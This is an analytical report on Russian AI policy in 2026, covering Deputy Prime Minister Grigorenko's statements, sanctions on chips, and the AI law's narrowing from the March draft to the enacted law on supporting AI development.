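A month later he tried to calm public fears. He said that people increasingly saw AI as either a cure for everything or a frightening replacement for human beings, and that the truth lay in between. "There is no need to be afraid, you need to try," he told Vesti, adding that people had to use AI properly, like any tool. This advice is more helpful to someone deciding whether to try a chatbot than to someone whose bank or employer has already decided to use AI.

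Grigorenko was more realistic about adoption inside organisations. In another interview, also on 8 July, he warned managers not to expect a ready-made service that works at once, because they would need time to change their procedures and would have to prepare employees psychologically. He gave the example of meeting minutes, which someone used to write by hand and which now appear at the press of a button. "Who is responsible if it made a mistake?" he asked, according to Vesti. In an office that sends instructions to ministries, an error in the minutes could lead officials to work on something nobody had decided. Grigorenko described such changes to internal procedures as normal but did not say who would be responsible for mistakes.

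Grigorenko was optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. When Вести asked in September 2026 how he would spend his free time if AI took over his routine work, he said he would turn to another task, because he had so many that he did not know how much AI it would take to give him any free time. Вести presented this as a general view that AI will let people switch to new tasks but will not free them from work. The argument is plausible for a deputy prime minister, who always has more to do, but weaker for a clerk who mainly writes minutes or summarises court cases, tasks that the Staff was giving to AI. RT reported that Putin had been more direct, accepting that AI might replace junior and mid-level employees.

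In October, Grigorenko told an international forum in Moscow that the state could use AI to speed up the whole economy and multiply productivity, according to ПРАЙМ's *Вице-премьер Григоренко назвал ИИ инструментом для улучшения экономики* (2026). He added that the widespread use of AI obliged the state to work out rules for it.

### Chips, computing power and the standing of Russian models

Sanctions limited this programme. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and since 2022 export restrictions have closed the ordinary routes by which Russian companies could buy the best ones. Companies can still buy substitutes, but these are more expensive or less powerful. The subcommittee's task of planning data centers was partly a response to the need for computing power. Putin has pointed to energy as a Russian advantage in AI, but while cheap electricity lowers the cost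 of running a data center, it does not remove the need for chips.

According to Вести headlines of 24 September 2026, Grigorenko said that countries, not companies, were competing in AI, and that Russia would win the global technology race with its own models. The federal AI project was more modest. Kesarev noted that even its indicators were built around catching up.

Indirect evidence also points to a wide gap. Realnoe Vremya reported that Russia ranked 30th, far behind China, the United States and the United Kingdom, in an AI readiness index first published in 2025. The index rates countries, not their models, so it does not measure how many months or years Russian chatbots are behind the best foreign ones. Ilya Nachvin, quoted in the newspaper's report on Tatarstan's AI programme, said Russia was not overtaking the United States and China because it did not have trillions of dollars to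 invest.

A model well behind the leading ones can still draft minutes or sort letters from the public, so broad adoption makes sense for such work. Designing machinery and writing complex software depend more on the model's strength, so a preference for domestic products in those areas could leave Russian companies with smaller productivity gains than Grigorenko promised.

Computing power is in short supply in Russia, and the war with Ukraine has also put data centers at physical risk. On 14 October 2026, Vesti reported on an attack on a Sberbank data center in the Volga town of Balakovo.

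## The 2026 AI law, from the March draft to Grigorenko's departure

On 6 February 2026, a year after Grigorenko called an AI law premature, his office announced that the government was writing one. The "flexible" framework law would cover health care, education, the courts and public safety, where mistakes by AI can do people the most harm. Businesses would face no new mandatory rules unless they ran critical infrastructure, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). The law would also establish who is responsible for an AI system's errors and what counts as a Russian model. www1.ru's *Bill on the safe use of artificial intelligence is being prepared* (2026) reported that the bill could reach the cabinet by the end of February.

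His office also suggested that courts treat the use of AI in a crime as an aggravating circumstance. This was another reversal, since the government had dismissed a separate bill on AI crime as premature in spring 2025.

### Grigorenko's reasons for a law

Grigorenko explained the timing on 8 April. He said the state should introduce rules when people need them, and cited estimates by large companies that more than 20 million Russians were using AI services. TASS gives no earlier figure, so the estimate is evidence that AI had become common, but not that April 2026 was the right moment for rules.

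In February, Grigorenko's office had spoken mainly of protecting citizens in sensitive fields, but by July he was describing industrial policy. He told Вести that legal definitions would let the government draw up long-term strategies and plans. A day later he told Вести that Russia needed agreed terms, and criteria for identifying its own developers, to support them in the competition between countries.

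This makes his change of position smaller than it first appears. In February 2025 he had objected to restrictions that might slow developers down, and few such objections apply to a law that mainly offers developers support. The digital ministry's first draft was more open to those objections.

Alexander Zhuravlev, a lawyer who took part in the drafting, gave his own reasons in Коммерсантъ's interview *Обучение ИИ на авторских текстах трудно назвать цитированием* (2026), saying that AI had moved from experiments to mass use by 2026 and that disputes over deepfakes and automated decisions were becoming routine. Paschenko (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Bill* that President Putin had also pointed to the need for a legal basis for AI. The President's support made it hard for Grigorenko, as a deputy prime minister, to keep waiting.

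### The March draft and its critics

The digital ministry published its draft on 18 March and took comments until 15 April. The law was to take effect on 1 September 2027. The draft went well beyond what Grigorenko's office had announced six weeks earlier, because it placed duties on companies throughout the economy. Operators of AI systems would have to test whether people could use them for illegal purposes, record incidents, and suspend a system at once if it threatened life or health. Officials could carry out unscheduled inspections and order operators to correct violations, according to KKMP.

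The draft also gave citizens new rights. Anyone affected by an automated decision would be notified, and people could appeal such decisions by public bodies without first going to court. In cases chosen by the government, they could insist on a service without AI. BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) warned that this last right would be expensive for companies that had already cut their human customer service, and that eighteen months might not be enough to prepare.

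Denis Baranov, head of the cybersecurity company Positive Technologies, feared that restrictions could slow companies' development, Ferra.ru (2026) reported. Writers, artists and other rights holders, by contrast, wanted to limit the training of AI on their work. The draft allowed any developer to extract information from a protected work if the developer had a lawful copy or the work was already public.

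The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation found that some of the draft's provisions contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The draft would have protected original works whether a person or an automated system had made them. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the later cuts to the council's criticism. That explanation is convincing for the cuts on copyright and liability, which are matters of civil law, but business probably had more to do with the removal of compulsory labels on AI content.

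Academics criticized the draft as vague. Paschenko found that it left the risk criteria, safety requirements and assessment procedures to subordinate acts, which made its effects hard to predict. The revision did not solve this problem, because it removed many of the provisions that needed detail and left the government to fill in much of the rest.

By June the drafters had cut the bill to 13 articles, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Grigorenko's Staff very likely took part in the rewriting, given its usual role, but it is uncertain who proposed each cut.

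### The law that parliament passed

The government sent the revised bill to the Duma on 25 June 2026. The Duma passed it in its second and third readings on 8 July, completing all three readings within two weeks. The upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The signed law appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Accounts differ on the adoption date mostly because they refer to different stages. Denuo uses the Duma's vote on 8 July, while Digital Policy Alert uses the upper house's approval on 17 July.

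The title also changed, from "On the Fundamentals of State Regulation of the Areas of Application of AI Technologies" in the March draft to "On Supporting the Development of AI Technologies" in the final law. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the final text, and comparing it with KKMP's account of the draft shows how much the drafters removed.

| Subject | Draft of 18 March 2026 | Enacted law |
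|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI models, systems and services of any size, except in defence, security and policing | Large foundation models |
| Model categories | Sovereign and national models with identical requirements, plus a register of "trusted" models | Sovereign and national models with different requirements |
| Labels on AI content | Compulsory, with checks by large platforms | Voluntary, but large platforms must let users add them |
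| Copyright in AI output | Protection for original works, whoever or whatever made them | No new rule on protection; providers must tell users who owns the rights |
| Training on protected works | Open to any developer, on conditions | Open to developers of sovereign and national models, on similar conditions |
| Liability for harm | Shared among developer, operator, service owner and user according to fault | No specific rules |
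| Foreign models | Other laws may ban or restrict cross-border AI; the government may require Russian models | No cross-border ban; the government may require Russian models |

The most important change from the March draft is the law's narrower scope. The draft defined AI broadly, as technology that imitates human cognitive functions. The enacted law also defines AI but regulates only large foundation models. To qualify, a model must perform many different tasks, serve as a basis for other software and have at least 1 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The parameter threshold is low for a chatbot, but a program that only reads X-rays or recommends products falls outside the law, however many people it affects. Large foundation models make up about 17% of the world AI market, according to an estimate cited in the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented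 on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026).

The enacted law therefore does little of what Grigorenko's office promised in February. Much of the AI in hospitals is specialised software of a kind the law does not cover. Chernovol, a researcher at the institute, notes that the law endorses a risk-based approach but does not set levels of risk or assign responsibility for damage. A patient harmed by an AI system still has to rely on general civil law. The citizens' rights in the March draft do not appear in Pepeliaev Group's or Denuo's summaries of the final text, which suggests that the drafters removed those too.

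The labelling rules, which start on 1 March 2027, are also weak. Social media platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let them label AI-generated audio and video, but nobody has to do so. Under the March draft, platforms with more than 100,000 daily users would have had to find unlabelled material and either label or delete it, which would have been expensive and led to mistakes. Voluntary labelling is cheap, but viewers can't conclude anything from a missing label.

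Rights holders got little from the revision. The enacted law contains an exception that lets developers of sovereign and national models train on protected works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely accessible. In June www1.ru had reported that the drafters left training on protected works to later acts, so either the exception returned before the final vote or the report was incomplete. Denuo expects this use to be free, since the law does not regulate payment. Authors can still object to training by other developers, but state-backed companies are likely to be among the largest users of their work.

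### How three models fare under the draft and the law

The practical differences are easier to see by comparing a foreign chatbot, a Russian model built on open-source parts, and a wholly Russian model.

Under the March draft, private companies could have used a chatbot that runs on servers abroad, such as ChatGPT, unless another law restricted cross-border AI. State information systems could not, because they had to choose from the register of trusted models, which process data only in Russia. The enacted law also allows private use, but *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) advises companies not to enter personal data, since this may count as a transfer abroad that they must report to the communications regulator.

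From 1 March 2027, the government can exclude the chatbot from any field it reserves for sovereign or national models. Systems already operating on that date have until 1 September 2032 to switch, but only if their data stays in Russia, so a service that depends on foreign servers does not get the extra time. Neither text provides state support for the chatbot's developer.

Russian companies that build their models on Qwen or DeepSeek, Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, gain the most from the rewriting of the March draft. That draft required Russians to carry out every stage of development and training in Russia, using data assembled there. These companies would not have met that requirement and would have lost the support tied to it. They could still have applied for the register of trusted models, which required security checks by the Federal Security Service and the state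 agency for technical protection, but not Russian origin.

Under the enacted law, the same company can seek national status. A Russian legal entity must control the model's essential characteristics, and the foreign parts must carry an open-source licence. The company must also be under Russian control and process users' requests in Russian-owned data centers in Russia. It then qualifies for easier access to state data and for state support, which may include money, property and guarantees. Its model may also be used in fields that the government closes to foreign models.

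The wholly Russian model would have met the March requirements for both statuses, but it would still have had to be on the trusted register to be used in state systems. Under the enacted law, it can become a sovereign model if its developer controls every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training. Developing a model this way costs much more than adapting an existing one, especially while sanctions make chips scarce. The law offers sovereign and national models the same kinds of support, so the extra cost will pay off only if the government reserves some uses or larger subsidies for sovereign models.

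A company that never applies for sovereign or national status for its model avoids most of the law's obligations. Only developers of models with one of these statuses have to take security measures, write operating rules and keep technical documentation. This fits the law's aim of supporting developers, but it means that developers of other large models, including foreign ones, have fewer safety duties under it than developers of the models the state has chosen to promote.

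### "No bans" and the power to require Russian models

Grigorenko repeatedly said the law banned nothing. At the St Petersburg economic forum in June, he said the government was not considering banning foreign neural networks, though the state sector and critical infrastructure should use Russian products. On 2 September, the day after the law took effect, he told Вести that it contained "not a single article, not a single word" about bans.

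He qualified this himself on 24 September, Вести reported. He said the law introduced no bans but made it possible to require Russian models in industries where the country needed to be sure that nobody would switch the model off, and that it followed Russian law and used Russian data.

The claim is accurate for a private person who wants to use a foreign chatbot. But for a hospital or power company in a reserved field, a rule that permits only Russian models bans all others, even if it appears in a government decree rather than the law itself. The law Grigorenko was describing lets the government impose bans but does not impose any itself. The explanatory note mentions mainly state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be broader.

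His argument about being switched off is reasonable where a service runs on foreign servers. A foreign company can cut off Russian customers overnight, and many did so after 2022. The argument is weaker for an open model that a ministry runs on its own computers, because the developer cannot turn it off. Requiring local hosting would therefore address the danger of a shutdown without requiring a Russian developer. Security agencies might still worry about hidden flaws in a foreign model, but the law allows foreign open-source parts in national models, so it does not remove that risk either.

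Both statuses also require official confirmation that the model complies with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Grigorenko backed this condition and said the government had wanted to "mark" Russian AI in order to support it. The check is voluntary, since a developer can do without either status. But a company that wants state customers will probably train its model to pass, and ordinary users of that model would then receive the same answers.

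### The working groups and the subordinate acts

After the law's adoption, the government created 18 working groups to put it into practice, one of them jointly with business. The group on support for developers was still incomplete on 2 September. According to Вести, Grigorenko said he kept asking its members what the support was meant to achieve, and called support for its own sake "very questionable, at the least". He wanted them to say what results each measure would bring, such as higher productivity. This was sensible, since developers have an interest in subsidies without conditions.

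On 24 September he told Вести that there was no talk of a second package of legislation and that regulation was not an end in itself. Officials were preparing the subordinate acts, including the criteria for sovereign and national models. He expected the law to be applied gradually over several years, which would reveal what needed fixing.

This was close to the argument he had made for waiting in 2025, now applied to the details of a law already in force. It has the same weakness. The government will learn from practice where developers have trouble, because developers sit in its working groups. People harmed by AI have no comparable way to reach officials, and the final text removed the March draft's duty on operators to record incidents, along with much else that might have informed officials about harm.

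### Risk and international rules

In his September interviews, Grigorenko treated dependence on foreign technology as a central danger. According to Ведомости, he also said that countries everywhere were looking for an approach that took account of citizens' interests without holding the technology back.

On 8 October he spoke at the Global Digital Forum in Moscow, in a session on whether the AI race needed common rules. According to CNews, he said that a country's laws apply within its territory, while AI operates across borders. Because national laws may also contradict each other, he argued that the world should agree on common rules that do not obstruct AI's development.

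The reasoning holds for services on the open internet. A developer in one country can reach users in a hundred others, and a deepfake made where rules are lax can do damage in a country with strict ones. But Russia's law shows that a state can regulate a good deal of AI by territory, through rules on where data centers are located, who owns companies and what public bodies buy. Common rules are most useful for what those methods cannot cover.

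Agreement would also be difficult if, as Grigorenko says, countries are racing each other, because each would have reason to favor rules that burden its rivals more than itself. The digital ministry's March draft described cooperation as a "single space" of trusted technologies in which Russia would play the leading role. Other countries with their own AI models would have had little reason to join on those terms.

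### Grigorenko's departure and the handover

Eleven days after the forum speech, the government's press service announced that Grigorenko had asked to move to other work and that Putin and Mishustin had agreed. It praised him as an effective manager and said he would be put forward for a state award, Вести reported. Officials gave no reason for the move and did not name his new post, according to Век. Mishustin was reorganising the cabinet at the time and had nominated Finance Minister Anton Siluanov for the rank of deputy prime minister, so the departure may have had nothing to do with AI.

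Putin dismissed Grigorenko on 22 October and appointed Okladnikova in his place, as Коммерсантъ reported. AI policy passed to Chernyshenko on 30 October.

When Chernyshenko took over the law, its main provisions, on sovereign and national models, were not due to take effect until 1 March 2027. Before developers can obtain either status, the government must decide how to check a model's values and which characteristics of a national model count as essential. It must also decide which fields to reserve for Russian models and what support to offer. In July, Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first subordinate acts in autumn 2026, but in late September Grigorenko's officials were still drafting them. Unlike Grigorenko, Chernyshenko does not run the Staff that prepares the decrees.
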